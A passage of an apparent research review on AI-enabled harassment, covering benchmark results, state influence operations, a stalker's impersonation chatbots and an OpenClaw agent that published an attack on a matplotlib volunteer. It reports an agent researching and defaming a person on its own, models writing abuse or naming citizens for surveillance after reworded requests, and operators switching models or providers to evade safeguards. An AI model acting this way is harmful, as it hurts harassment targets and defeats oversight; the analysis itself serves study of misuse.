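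Padhi and colleagues conclude that hosted models can be as vulnerable as open-weight ones, or more so. This is a fair description of the text these two models produced, but the experiment didn't test whether Google would notice an ordinary customer generating thousands of abusive messages and close the account.

### How reliable the scores are

Human annotators checked only part of the scoring. Three people rated 480 of the synthetic conversations for severity and realism, and an AI judge gave the same broad answer 69% to 80% of the time. The judge tended to rate the harassment as less severe than they did. Two trained annotators also labelled a sample of messages from the main experiment, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with the judge about harassment, so the accuracy of the attack success rates is unknown.

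The benchmark defines flooding as repeating the same message or posting nonsense to drown out the victim. The judge found flooding in less than 1% of Llama's conversations, but it read one message at a time, so it could not detect whether a message repeated an earlier one. The benchmark also simulated only one harasser, so it did not test flooding from many accounts at once. The experiment tests the writing of abuse, which is only one of the tasks in a harassment campaign.

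Padhi and colleagues also report that the models imitated human personality types, such as the narcissist and the manipulator. For example, annotators judged that the fine-tuned Llama pursued prestige or status in 94.1% of cases when it had hostile context. This equals 16 out of 17, and the other percentages given for this version (88.2%, 82.4%, 76.5% and 47.1%) are also multiples of one seventeenth. The sample was therefore probably tiny, so the finding is best treated as a description of a few conversations.

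### Tests of other models

Unmodified models could write usable abuse well before this experiment. In a report for UNESCO, Chowdhury (*Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence in an Era of Generative AI*, 2023) tried to misuse a hosted chatbot and an open-weight one as a reasonably skilled attacker might. The hosted chatbot first answered a request for hostile comments with a reminder about ethics, but it wrote insults after some rewording. It attacked both the looks and the opinions of a fictional woman, but only the looks of a fictional man. It also wrote code for posting comments automatically.

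The open-weight chatbot wrote similar code but kept stopping with an error partway through its insults. Chowdhury rated the potential impact of the hosted chatbot's harassing text as high and that of the open-weight chatbot's text as medium. When asked to falsify biographies, the hosted chatbot resisted for some time before adding an invented cheating story, attributed to the New York Times, to Chowdhury's own biography. The change did not carry over to new sessions. The open-weight chatbot readily rewrote the life of Jane Austen and made up extra details.

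The report describes these as one-off experiments and recommends more rigorous testing. They are useful mainly as evidence that, in 2023, a harasser with a little patience could get a hosted chatbot to write abuse.

Later work supports the finding that a role or a hostile context can be enough to produce harassment. In simulations of a guard and a prisoner, *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) found harassment even when the characters had no assigned personality, and its level depended mostly on the guard. In conversations between people and companion chatbots, *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found no significant difference between the two sides' harassment scores. Both results are consistent with models adopting the tone of a conversation, as Gemini seems to have done, though neither study compared a fine-tuned model with its original.

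Two papers from June 2026 show how much conversation length matters. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three AI assistants on the same harmful aims, both stated in a single request and spread over several turns by a simulated user. The assistants produced far more harmful answers in the longer conversations, even the assistants that had seemed robust to single requests. Tests that count refusals of single requests may therefore underestimate how much an unmodified model will help a patient harasser.

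*Agentic Relationship Harm* (2026) comes closer to harassment. Its scenarios include sustained pressure on someone, repeated contact, and following them from one channel to another. The AI gave harmful help in 6 of the 20 scenarios written from the attacker's side and in none of the 20 written from the victim's. Adding a filter for this kind of abuse reduced the 6 to 0. Twenty scenarios are too few for a precise rate, and a harasser running a private copy of a model could leave out the filter.

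Harassment is a small part of broader safety tests. *AgentHarm* (2024) tests whether AI agents will use software tools to carry out malicious tasks. Ten of its 110 basic tasks concern harassment.

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison by Padhi and colleagues with newer models. Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025. A current open-weight model would probably write more varied and better-targeted abuse, with or without fine-tuning. It is unknown whether the gap between original and fine-tuned versions has grown or shrunk.

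### How realistic the simulated abuse is

The simulated victims in these experiments keep answering, but many real targets would block the sender or stop replying. Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, 2026) partly checked how realistic such conversations are. They took ten group chats in which teenagers had acted out bullying scenarios and compared them with conversations that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Grok-2 had written for the same scenarios. When a model refused, the researchers repeated the request until they had 40 conversations from each model.

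Three experts read excerpts without knowing which were synthetic. They recognised bullying in all the excerpts from Llama and Grok, but in only two-thirds of those from GPT-4o. On a five-point scale of realism, Llama's excerpts scored 4.36, almost the same as the 4.38 for the teenagers' excerpts, while GPT-4o's scored 4.11 and Grok's 4.04. Kazemi and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, as released, with its safety training in place. Its score is probably the best evidence that people can generate believable bullying text without fine-tuning a model.

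The models' bullies differed from the teenagers' in ways that the experts' scores do not reflect. Compared with the teenage bullies, Grok's swore about four times as often and GPT-4o's far less. Mockery that makes bystanders laugh is a large part of real bullying, and the models wrote less of it. About 13% of the teenage bullies' messages were humorous, compared with 11% for GPT-4o, 6% for Llama and 3% for Grok.

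The simulated victims were also more apologetic and defensive than the teenage ones. Apologies and defensive statements made up 59% of victims' messages in Llama's conversations and 77% in Grok's, compared with 50% for the teenagers. The teenage victims also used the word "you" more often, which suggests that they answered their bullies more directly. Simulated victims may therefore be easier targets than real ones. In the planning conditions of the earlier benchmark, Padhi and colleagues had instructed the victim to think about avoidance and appeasement.

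Hostility in the teenagers' chats peaked early and again around the middle, then faded towards the end. Llama's and GPT-4o's hostility loosely followed the same pattern, while Grok's tended to move in the opposite direction. The teenagers were acting as well, and ten chats are a small sample of how teenagers behave, let alone of how adults conduct a campaign against a journalist or a former partner.

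### How people react to abuse from a machine

None of these experiments measured harm to a person, which is a serious gap because a high attack success rate shows only that a judge recognised abuse in a text. No controlled study seems to have tested whether the same abuse hurts more or less when the reader believes a machine wrote it.

In the closest experiment, by Roth, Reig and colleagues (*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions*, 2019), forty people played 35 rounds of a game against a humanoid robot that made either encouraging or discouraging comments, regardless of how well they were doing. The discouraging comments were much milder than abuse. In each round the player chose one of eight gates, each with a reward, a penalty and a stated chance of meeting a guard.

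Roth and colleagues measured how closely people's choices followed the expected value of each gate, U. In their model, the probability of choosing a gate is proportional to e^(λU), where λ measures rationality. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player chooses the best gate more reliably. The estimated λ was 0.583 for players who heard encouragement and 0.506 for those who heard discouragement. If one gate was worth a point more than another, the encouraged players were 1.79 times (e^0.583) as likely to choose it as the other gate, and the discouraged players 1.66 times.

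The effect was small, and it reversed in the first session of a subgroup who later played a second one. Players also formed a worse opinion of the discouraging robot. They all knew that a machine was talking, so the experiment is weak evidence that negative remarks can affect people who know that no human made them. It had no human opponent for comparison, and a physical robot making eye contact is quite different from a message on a phone.

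In a more recent study of bystanders, Yang, Jia and colleagues (*Attention*, 2026) put 34 young adults on a simulated social network where AI characters played bullies, victims and onlookers. The participants knew that the characters were fictional. Some scrolled past the bullying, and others confused the victim with the bully for up to 30 minutes. This might mean that people take machine-written abuse less seriously, but according to earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite, fewer than 30% of young adults intervene in real cases. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether knowing the characters were fictional changed how participants behaved.

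That knowledge could make the target feel better or worse. Someone who learns that one person with a program sent five hundred messages may be relieved that five hundred people don't hate them. But that one person still singled them out, and may know where they live. Researchers could study this by showing volunteers identical messages and varying only the stated author, though for ethical reasons the messages would have to be much milder than those in a real campaign.

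## Campaigns by states and political operators

A government can pay staff to spend years trying to silence a critic, so it needs a language model less than a lone harasser does. But companies and researchers investigate governments more closely than private harassers, so state campaigns are the best-documented real cases of AI used against particular people. The most detailed case is Chinese, and it became public because one of the people involved used ChatGPT to edit internal reports.

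### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company banned after linking it to someone associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against the government's critics at home and abroad. One status report put the number of operators in the user's province at 300, and others mentioned similar teams in other provinces. The operators used thousands of accounts, many of them fake, on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms.

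The user mentioned over 100 tactics, and the ones used against individuals cover most of the tasks in a harassment campaign. In one case, operators falsely announced the death of the dissident Jie Lijian and, according to the user, mass-posted a fake obituary and gravestone photographs they had made. Voice of America reported in October 2023 that such material had spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI's investigators also found an X account, presented as Jie's funeral committee, that posted an obituary that same month.

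The campaign against Hui Bo, another critic, relied on X's complaints system. Operators said they had posted abuse under his posts, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of reports that his replies broke the rules. They also opened dozens of accounts with his name and picture, so that anyone searching for him would find an impostor. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone sent the reports, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's real account, and the top search results for his name included many fake accounts.

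Operators used more than 50 fake accounts to target a pro-Taiwan account on X, posting hostile comments, sending terrorist images by direct message and filing false reports. The user mentioned supporting some of the false reports with AI-generated screenshots, one of the few specific acts of abuse that OpenAI links to AI.

Some of the pressure happened offline. The user said operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. In China, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of the posters online as if someone else had made them.

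Most of this account comes from one person's status reports, and people who write status reports usually want their work to look successful. OpenAI's investigators found public posts that matched several of the claims, including a rare hashtag in one case. They could not check the other claims, and a match does not prove who wrote the post.

### What the local models contributed

According to the user, the teams used AI systematically to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and handle paperwork. OpenAI concluded that the teams relied mainly on open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, running on their own machines. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in pictures. OpenAI could not confirm this. Its investigators don't mention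 fine-tuning or say whether anyone had removed the models' safety training.

Some of the operators' best-corroborated work came before either model was released, which limits what the models can have contributed. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The false news of Jie's death spread in August 2023. A smear that tied three dissidents to a sex scandal began around the middle of that year, and a website with the personal details of more than 20 dissidents was online by May 2024.

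States and political operators may have used earlier models, but they already had plenty of experience running harassment campaigns without them. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents, breaking into their livestreams and publishing one dissident's private details. A local model would probably help such a team work faster and write better in foreign languages, and might let it use fewer staff, but it adds almost no new kinds of attack.

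Secrecy may matter more. OpenAI learned about the operations only because someone put the status reports into a hosted chatbot. If that person had also used Qwen to edit the reports, OpenAI would never have seen them.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan included posting negative comments about her, sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents, and accusing her of far-right sympathies. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, already under way.

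The operators of a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister may have switched to an open-weight model after ChatGPT refused to help, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that OpenAI thought the campaign had probably used locally hosted Chinese models. In its own report, OpenAI says only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The operators could have written the posts themselves, as they had done for years.

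An account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, posted five cartoons, including some that mocked Takaichi under the campaign's hashtag. The account's owner labeled four of them as AI-generated. OpenAI found no sign that its models had made the cartoons and doesn't identify the model that did.

Very few people saw the campaign's content. The most popular image that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. These removals probably hindered the operators more than ChatGPT's refusal, which delayed them by about two weeks at most.

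### Low reach and claims of silenced critics

The wider operations also drew little public response. In one update, the user wrote that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. If the unit was the provincial team of 300, that is about 170 posts per operator, which people can easily write without AI. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI doesn't give the unit's size or the period covered.

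The user claimed more success with the targets themselves, saying that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely, and that platforms had taken down some of their accounts. OpenAI cautions against dismissing these claims lightly, given the physical and psychological harassment the user described, but it couldn't verify them. Three of the targets it names were still active on X at the end of November 2025.

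Researchers usually judge such campaigns by their effect on the public. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but questions whether they change public opinion. A campaign to frighten a dissident doesn't need to change public opinion, so it may do serious harm even if few people see it.

The effect of harassment on its target can be hard to measure. In January 2025, the operator of one X account posted nine replies to a single post by Li Ying, a dissident known online as "Teacher Li". The replies insulted Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders and accused them of spying. The account was then inactive until November, when it joined the attacks on Takaichi. Nine replies add very little to any measure of reach, and so many people write to Li that he may have read all of them or none.

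### Requests to a hosted model in 2026

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The people behind the first group seem to have worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They mainly produced posts blaming data centres for high American electricity prices. They also targeted Li again, asking ChatGPT for public information about him and for short comments insulting him, aimed at his team's X account. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. The group also tried to harass at least three other Chinese commentators, but OpenAI doesn't say how ChatGPT responded to those requests.

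The second group had more success. One of its users called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The group used ChatGPT to write large batches of short comments on many subjects, including some that harassed Chinese dissidents. OpenAI doesn't quote the harassing comments, so they may have been fairly mild. Even so, ChatGPT refused to insult one dissident but helped harass others, perhaps because the two groups worded their requests differently.

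Both groups could have avoided a ban by using a downloaded Chinese model, and OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose a hosted American one. They also used ChatGPT for many other jobs, including cartoons, work reports and, in the first group, code for logging in to several platforms. A service that does all of this well may be worth the risk of a ban. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which grades the spread of influence campaigns from 1 to 6, and most of the posts it found drew little or no response.

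### From GPT-4chan to a reply network on X

The first well-known demonstration of a model fine-tuned to produce abuse was GPT-4chan, in 2022. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned an open-weight model on posts from the message board 4chan and had bots publish its output there. The bots posted thousands of messages, many of them offensive, on a board where offensive posts were already common. Kilcher was not targeting a particular person, so the stunt showed that such a model could blend in with abusive users, but it did not show how the model could harm an individual target.

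Two years later, an unidentified operator was using a ready-made uncensored model for political purposes. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, identified at least 686 accounts on X that posed as conservative Americans and had made over 130,000 posts since January 2024. The accounts only replied to other people's posts and never answered anyone who wrote back.

The operators started with an OpenAI model and switched to an uncensored one in June 2024. Linvill and Warren know this because some posts included the model's self-introduction or fragments of its instructions. They don't specify which version of the uncensored model was used, but the web pages they cite describe versions built on open-weight models from Mistral. The uncensored model's developer had fine-tuned it to refuse less, and nothing suggests that the operators trained it further. They seem to have added instructions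 telling it never to refuse, but at least one post still contained a refusal.

The network's switch from a hosted model to an uncensored one allows a rare comparison of the two types in use by the same operators. Its output rose sharply from mid-June, around the time of the switch. However, its posts about the presidential race increased just before the televised debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in late June, so the election calendar could explain the rise equally well.

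The hosted model also seems to have complied with requests to attack politicians. Before switching models, the network made more than 1,200 posts about Ohio's March Republican Senate primary, and in May it attacked three Democratic senators over a pandemic treaty. The operators may have changed models to save money or avoid a ban, but Linvill and Warren could not ask them.

Most of the network's political posts were propaganda about named people rather than harassment of them. They praised Trump and disparaged his opponents, mostly through opinions, with few outright falsehoods. A large share of all the network's posts were about sport, probably to make the accounts look normal. Senator Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin came closest to being the target of a sustained campaign, since the attacks on her continued for months with one break. At least one reply went directly to another senator's account.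 Linvill and Warren report no threats or exposure of private information.

By mid-September the posts had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes, or about one reaction for every 23 posts. A typical post had several dozen views, which adds up to a few million across the network. Linvill and Warren thought the operation was probably cheap compared with the human troll farms of 2016 and 2020, though they didn't estimate its cost. They could not identify the operators but considered an American campaign a more plausible source than a foreign government.

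### CopyCop

The Russian network CopyCop, which reached far more people, also seems to have used an uncensored model. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, attributes more than 300 websites set up that year to the network. Most pose as local news outlets. The company's analysts think John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and Russian military intelligence.

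Researchers judge that CopyCop probably generates its articles with an uncensored version of Meta's small, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, run on its own servers. Their evidence includes stray chatbot text in published articles, a computer script visible in a television interview with Dougan, and his public comments. One article contained model output that put its knowledge cutoff at January 2023. The most likely candidate's cutoff is March 2023, but models often output the wrong date. The evidence that CopyCop hosts an open-weight model itself is therefore strong, though it is weaker on which version.

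Someone else had already removed the model's safety training, but Dougan wanted to change models further. At a meeting in January 2025, he said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning Western models. Such fine-tuning would teach a model a political viewpoint and has little to do with abuse. Recorded Future doesn't establish whether Dougan carried it out.

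CopyCop uses the language model mainly to rewrite real news stories, often with a pro-Russian slant, so that its websites look like working newspapers. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried stories that CopyCop had invented or been mentioned on social media. The rest published only rewritten news.

The attacks on named people used other material, most of it probably prepared by the think tank. In a deepfake video, a girl said to be 16 accused Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, of sexual abuse. Another story used a forged letter to claim that Ukraine's president was paying journalists to attack Trump, and it accused the Washington Post reporter Catherine Belton of playing a key role. CopyCop has also published a false story under the name of a real Romanian journalist. It once set up a fake BBC website to target Mike Wendling, a journalist who had covered Dougan.

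The attacks on Belton and Wendling are the closest to harassment, because they single out reporters for their work. A language model may have written some of the text, but the harm depends on the forgery and impersonation. Recorded Future doesn't describe anyone using the Llama model to send abuse to a target.

Recorded Future's analysts suggest that removing the model's safety training made it worse at following instructions, which would explain why its stray remarks ended up in published articles. But a model that small makes such mistakes even with its safety training intact, and current open-weight models would make fewer.

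CopyCop's stories regularly reach category 3 or 4 on the Breakout Scale, meaning they spread across several platforms or into mainstream media, mainly through pro-Russian influencers. OpenAI's February report gives evidence from another Russian operation that an account's following affects how far a post spreads. One user had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 on an account with 827 followers.

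### Cases disclosed in autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of the political ones used Claude, the company's hosted model, and several targeted particular people. A user whose aims matched those of Chinese state security planned a campaign of mass reporting and bot activity against Uyghur journalists abroad, especially at the Uyghur Post. Claude declined to create large numbers of fake personas for this user. Anthropic doesn't report that the campaign took place.

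In another case, the company traced a political manipulation service aimed at Malaysia to a technology firm in Istanbul. Its operators ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X and used Claude to produce dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude identified one dossier as political defamation and refused to continue, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued their work. The operation spread across several platforms but did not reach a genuine audience.

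A user linked to a Chinese police academy also got past a refusal by rewording a request. Claude, a hosted model with its safety training intact, at first refused to prepare a report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing dissent. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as close monitoring and coercive questioning. This could be far more serious for those people than a thousand insults on X.

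An Iranian security unit had Claude write software that files mass complaints on Telegram. Claude refused the unit's explicit requests for propaganda and profiles of people, but it often agreed to write the tools. Training a model to recognise abusive text may not teach it to notice when ordinary code will be used for abuse.

Anthropic also describes a group aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement that impersonated a real activist. The group used Claude to learn the activist's style from roughly 8,400 Telegram posts and then to hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know the account was AI-assisted. The group seems to have done this without fine-tuning, by giving a hosted model enough examples.

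The cases that followed in October were mostly propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian operation with a fake research centre and an Iranian one with invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

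In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company has seen operators switch to open-weight models when its safeguards or bans created too much friction. A consultant for Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system, which the service then ran on its own machines with a local model, so banning the consultant did not affect it. This case involved surveillance rather than harassment, and Klein gives no figures for how often operators switch or what they do afterwards.

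Hosted models probably appear in so many of these cases because their providers keep records. When a campaign uses only downloaded models, outsiders have to find it through the accounts it runs or through mistakes, such as a model's remarks left in a published post. The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of which kind of model harassers use more.

### The cases compared

In this table, a model counts as fine-tuned if anyone had altered it, including someone other than the operators.

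| Case | Model, and whether fine-tuned | People targeted | What the AI did | Evidence | Effect seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Open-weight model, fine-tuned on forum posts | Nobody in particular | Wrote the posts | Its maker's own account | No measured harm to a particular person |
| Reply network on X, 2024 | OpenAI model, then an uncensored model fine-tuned by its developer | US election candidates | Wrote replies to other users | Strong: model remarks in posts found by Linvill and Warren | About one reaction per 23 posts |
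| CopyCop, 2025 | Probably uncensored Llama 3; further fine-tuning planned but unconfirmed | Politicians and journalists | Mainly rewrote news; deepfakes carried some of the personal attacks | Strong for a self-hosted model, weaker for the version, according to Recorded Future | Wide spread, mainly through influencers |
| Chinese "cyber special operations", reported February 2026 | Mainly local open-weight models; trials of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 unconfirmed; fine-tuning not mentioned | Dissidents, including Li Ying, Hui Bo and Jie Lijian | Monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and paperwork | One user's reports, partly matched to public posts by OpenAI | Under 0.3% of one unit's posts had more than 300 shares or comments; unverified claims that targets fell silent |
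| Campaign against Takaichi, 2025 | Unknown; ChatGPT refused to plan it | Sanae Takaichi | Made some of the cartoons | The same user's reports and a matching hashtag | Almost no views |
| First ChatGPT group, June 2026 | Hosted; fine-tuning not mentioned | Li Ying and at least three commentators | Refused personal attacks on Li | Requests seen by OpenAI | Little or no response to most posts found |
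| Second ChatGPT group, June 2026 | Hosted; fine-tuning not mentioned | Chinese dissidents | Wrote harassing comments in bulk | Requests seen by OpenAI | Little or no response to most posts found |
| Plan against Uyghur journalists, 2026 | Claude, hosted; fine-tuning not mentioned | Journalists, notably at the Uyghur Post | Helped plan mass reporting and bot activity | Requests seen by Anthropic | None reported |
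| Malaysian manipulation service, 2026 | Claude, hosted; fine-tuning not mentioned | An opposition politician and civil society groups | Wrote false dossiers and built tools for running fake accounts | Requests seen by Anthropic, plus matching accounts | No genuine audience found |
| Chinese police academy user, 2026 | Claude, hosted; fine-tuning not mentioned | Ten private citizens | Named them for monitoring or questioning, after first refusing | Requests seen by Anthropic | Unknown |
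| Iranian security unit, 2026 | Claude, hosted; fine-tuning not mentioned | Telegram users | Wrote software for mass complaints | Requests seen by Anthropic | Unknown |
| Impersonation of an Iranian activist, 2026 | Claude, hosted; imitated from examples | The activist and his contacts | Held conversations in the activist's style | Requests seen by Anthropic | Contacts apparently unaware of the AI |

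## Lone abusers and autonomous agents

Someone who stalks a colleague or a former partner usually has to do all the research, write every message and run every account alone, while a Chinese police unit can assign hundreds of operators to its targets. If AI can do work that used to take a group, it should matter more to private abusers than to states. In the few well-documented cases, AI did some of the abuser's work. None of the sources on these cases identifies an open-weight model, let alone a fine-tuned one.

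### The chatbots that impersonated a professor

James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, spent 16 years harassing women he knew and began using AI chatbots near the end of that period. One of his main targets was a university professor who had once been his friend. Florence admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) that he created at least three chatbots in her name between about September 2023 and July 2024.

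The Guardian's *A man stalked a professor for six years* (2025) names two services that the stalker, Florence, used: CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI, where people design characters for other visitors to chat with. Florence supplied the professor's address, her work history, her husband's name and workplace, and the date of her mother's death. The chatbots could use these details in sexual conversations with strangers. If someone asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and invite them over.

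The Guardian reports that strangers pulled into her driveway and parked outside the house. She and her husband installed cameras and put sleigh bells on the inside door handles, and she now carries pepper spray and knives. The statement of facts doesn't mention these visitors. By February 2023, months before the first chatbot, Florence had also put her address on a website for humiliating women, so some of the visitors may have found it there.

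Neither source says which language models the chatbots used. Florence reached them through other companies' websites, so those companies could have logged what he typed. But either service might have run an open-weight model on its own servers, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of sites that offer uncensored ones. Florence seems to have given each chatbot a written description of the professor, which requires no fine-tuning.

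### What the chatbots added

Florence had impersonated the professor long before he had a chatbot. In late 2017 he posted an advertisement that appeared to come from her in a Craigslist section for casual sex. To keep up that kind of deception, an impersonator has to answer everyone who replies. A chatbot can do this work for any number of people at any hour, without the impersonator present. This is probably the clearest example in these cases of AI taking the place of helpers.

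He had also turned a group against another victim without using AI. In 2013, ten years before the chatbots, he used a fake Facebook account with altered photographs of her to befriend her classmates and friends. People at her school who had seen the pictures regularly teased and harassed her.

Most of the campaign against the professor didn't depend on the chatbots. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Florence used at least 30 accounts on at least 15 websites against her. The Guardian reports that she and her husband received about 60 texts, calls and emails between the end of January 2023 and August 2024, or about three a month. Some were abusive, and others alerted her to new accounts or posts about her. The first seven months were before the chatbots, but without monthly figures we can't tell whether the messages increased afterwards.

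The altered images probably brought more strangers into the harassment than the chatbots did. Florence posted them with the professor's contact details and urged viewers to spread them. Some viewers then threatened to send the pictures to the professor's colleagues or students unless she made sexual images for them. According to 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, the charges include posting 128 images 687 times on a single forum.

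It isn't clear how many of the images involved AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign* said Florence had used generative AI to make pornographic images of his victims, but the statement of facts calls the pictures only "edited" or "digitally altered". He had been pasting women's faces onto other people's naked bodies since about 2010, so AI did not give him the idea or the ability, though it may have made the work faster or the results more convincing.

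The number of victims also differs between sources. The Guardian mentions the professor, six other women and a 17-year-old girl. The statement of facts describes seven victims in all, one of whom was 17 when he began contacting her under a false name and another about 15. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he stalked more than a dozen women, using 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms.

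On 23 July 2025 a federal judge in Boston sentenced Florence to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release. He had pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. The possession charge carried up to 20 years and each cyberstalking charge up to five, so the sentence length doesn't show how seriously the court took the chatbots.

Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation that works against sexual violence, told the Guardian that such harassment has "been done forever", but that Florence's tools "made the damage so much worse". He is plainly right that the harassment is not new. The tools plausibly made the damage worse for the professor, who had to fear a visit from anyone who had chatted with an imitation of her. But for the women Florence had targeted since 2008, most of the damage came before he had them.

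### An AI agent attacks a software volunteer

Florence had to set up his chatbots and tell them about the professor, but in February 2026 an AI agent found out about its target, Scott Shambaugh, by itself. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026), the first of his four blog posts about the attack, describes an agent called MJ Rathbun that had proposed a change to matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts with little supervision.

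Shambaugh rejected the change. Matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution, and he had set this task aside to help beginners join the project. The agent then searched his past contributions and looked for personal information about him online. On 11 February it published a post of about 1,100 words that called him prejudiced and insecure, said he was afraid AI would replace him, and included some false details.

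The agent also posted a link to the attack in the public discussion of the rejected code. A second post described the dispute as a fight against "gatekeeping". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

With help from a reader, Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours into that period. A person working alone could hardly have kept this up, so the pattern shows that software was running, but the operator could still have sent it an instruction at any point.

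About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's fourth post reproduces the operator's explanation that the agent was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator said they had sent it mostly short messages, often telling it to answer other people without asking first, and had not read the attack before it appeared. When the agent reported complaints about the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally. They did not explain why they left it running for six more days.

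The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator didn't name the models. The AI Incident Database (2026), which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the agent and OpenClaw by name but the model behind them only as an "Unknown large language model". Some of the models may have been open-weight, since people run OpenClaw with both commercial and open models, but nobody has established this. Nothing in the operator's account suggests fine-tuning.

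A page of plain English described the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down and to support free speech, but also not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh points out that there was no sign of the elaborate prompts people use to get round safety training.

He had earlier argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their websites. They might, but the operator could have been using the same companies' models through OpenClaw. The agent also had a personality and a quarrel to respond to, which a single request doesn't supply. In the experiment by Padhi and colleagues, Google's hosted model wrote far more abuse when it had a hostile conversation to continue. The attack on Shambaugh is therefore weak evidence that the agent used an uncensored model.

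### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. The last two possibilities add up to a one in four chance that someone deliberately attacked him.

He has several reasons for thinking that the agent acted alone. It produced the research and two long posts faster than a person could have. The style of the attack differs from that of the operator, who makes spelling mistakes and goes off topic. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd for someone trying to cause trouble. None of this rules out the possibility that the operator gave a brief instruction and the agent then did the research and writing itself.

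The operator's own version of events is hard to check. It seems genuine because someone with access to the agent's GitHub account published it, according to Metodo Viral's *Autonomous agents and online harassment in the AI era*, but its contents could still be false. One line says that the operator "did tell it what to say or how to respond". The surrounding sentences suggest that a "not" is missing, which would reverse the line's meaning about the operator's control over the agent.

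Willison (2026), a software developer who wrote about the case the day after the attack, thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but added that an operator could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control. A reader of Shambaugh's blog found the attack so unlike the agent's other posts that she suspected a person was using the agent to play a character.

Even if the agent acted alone, it may not have written the page that describes its personality. By default, OpenClaw encourages agents to edit that page, and the operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Other lines contain mistakes typical of a person. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several of the lines, the agent changed or added others, and nobody paid much attention.

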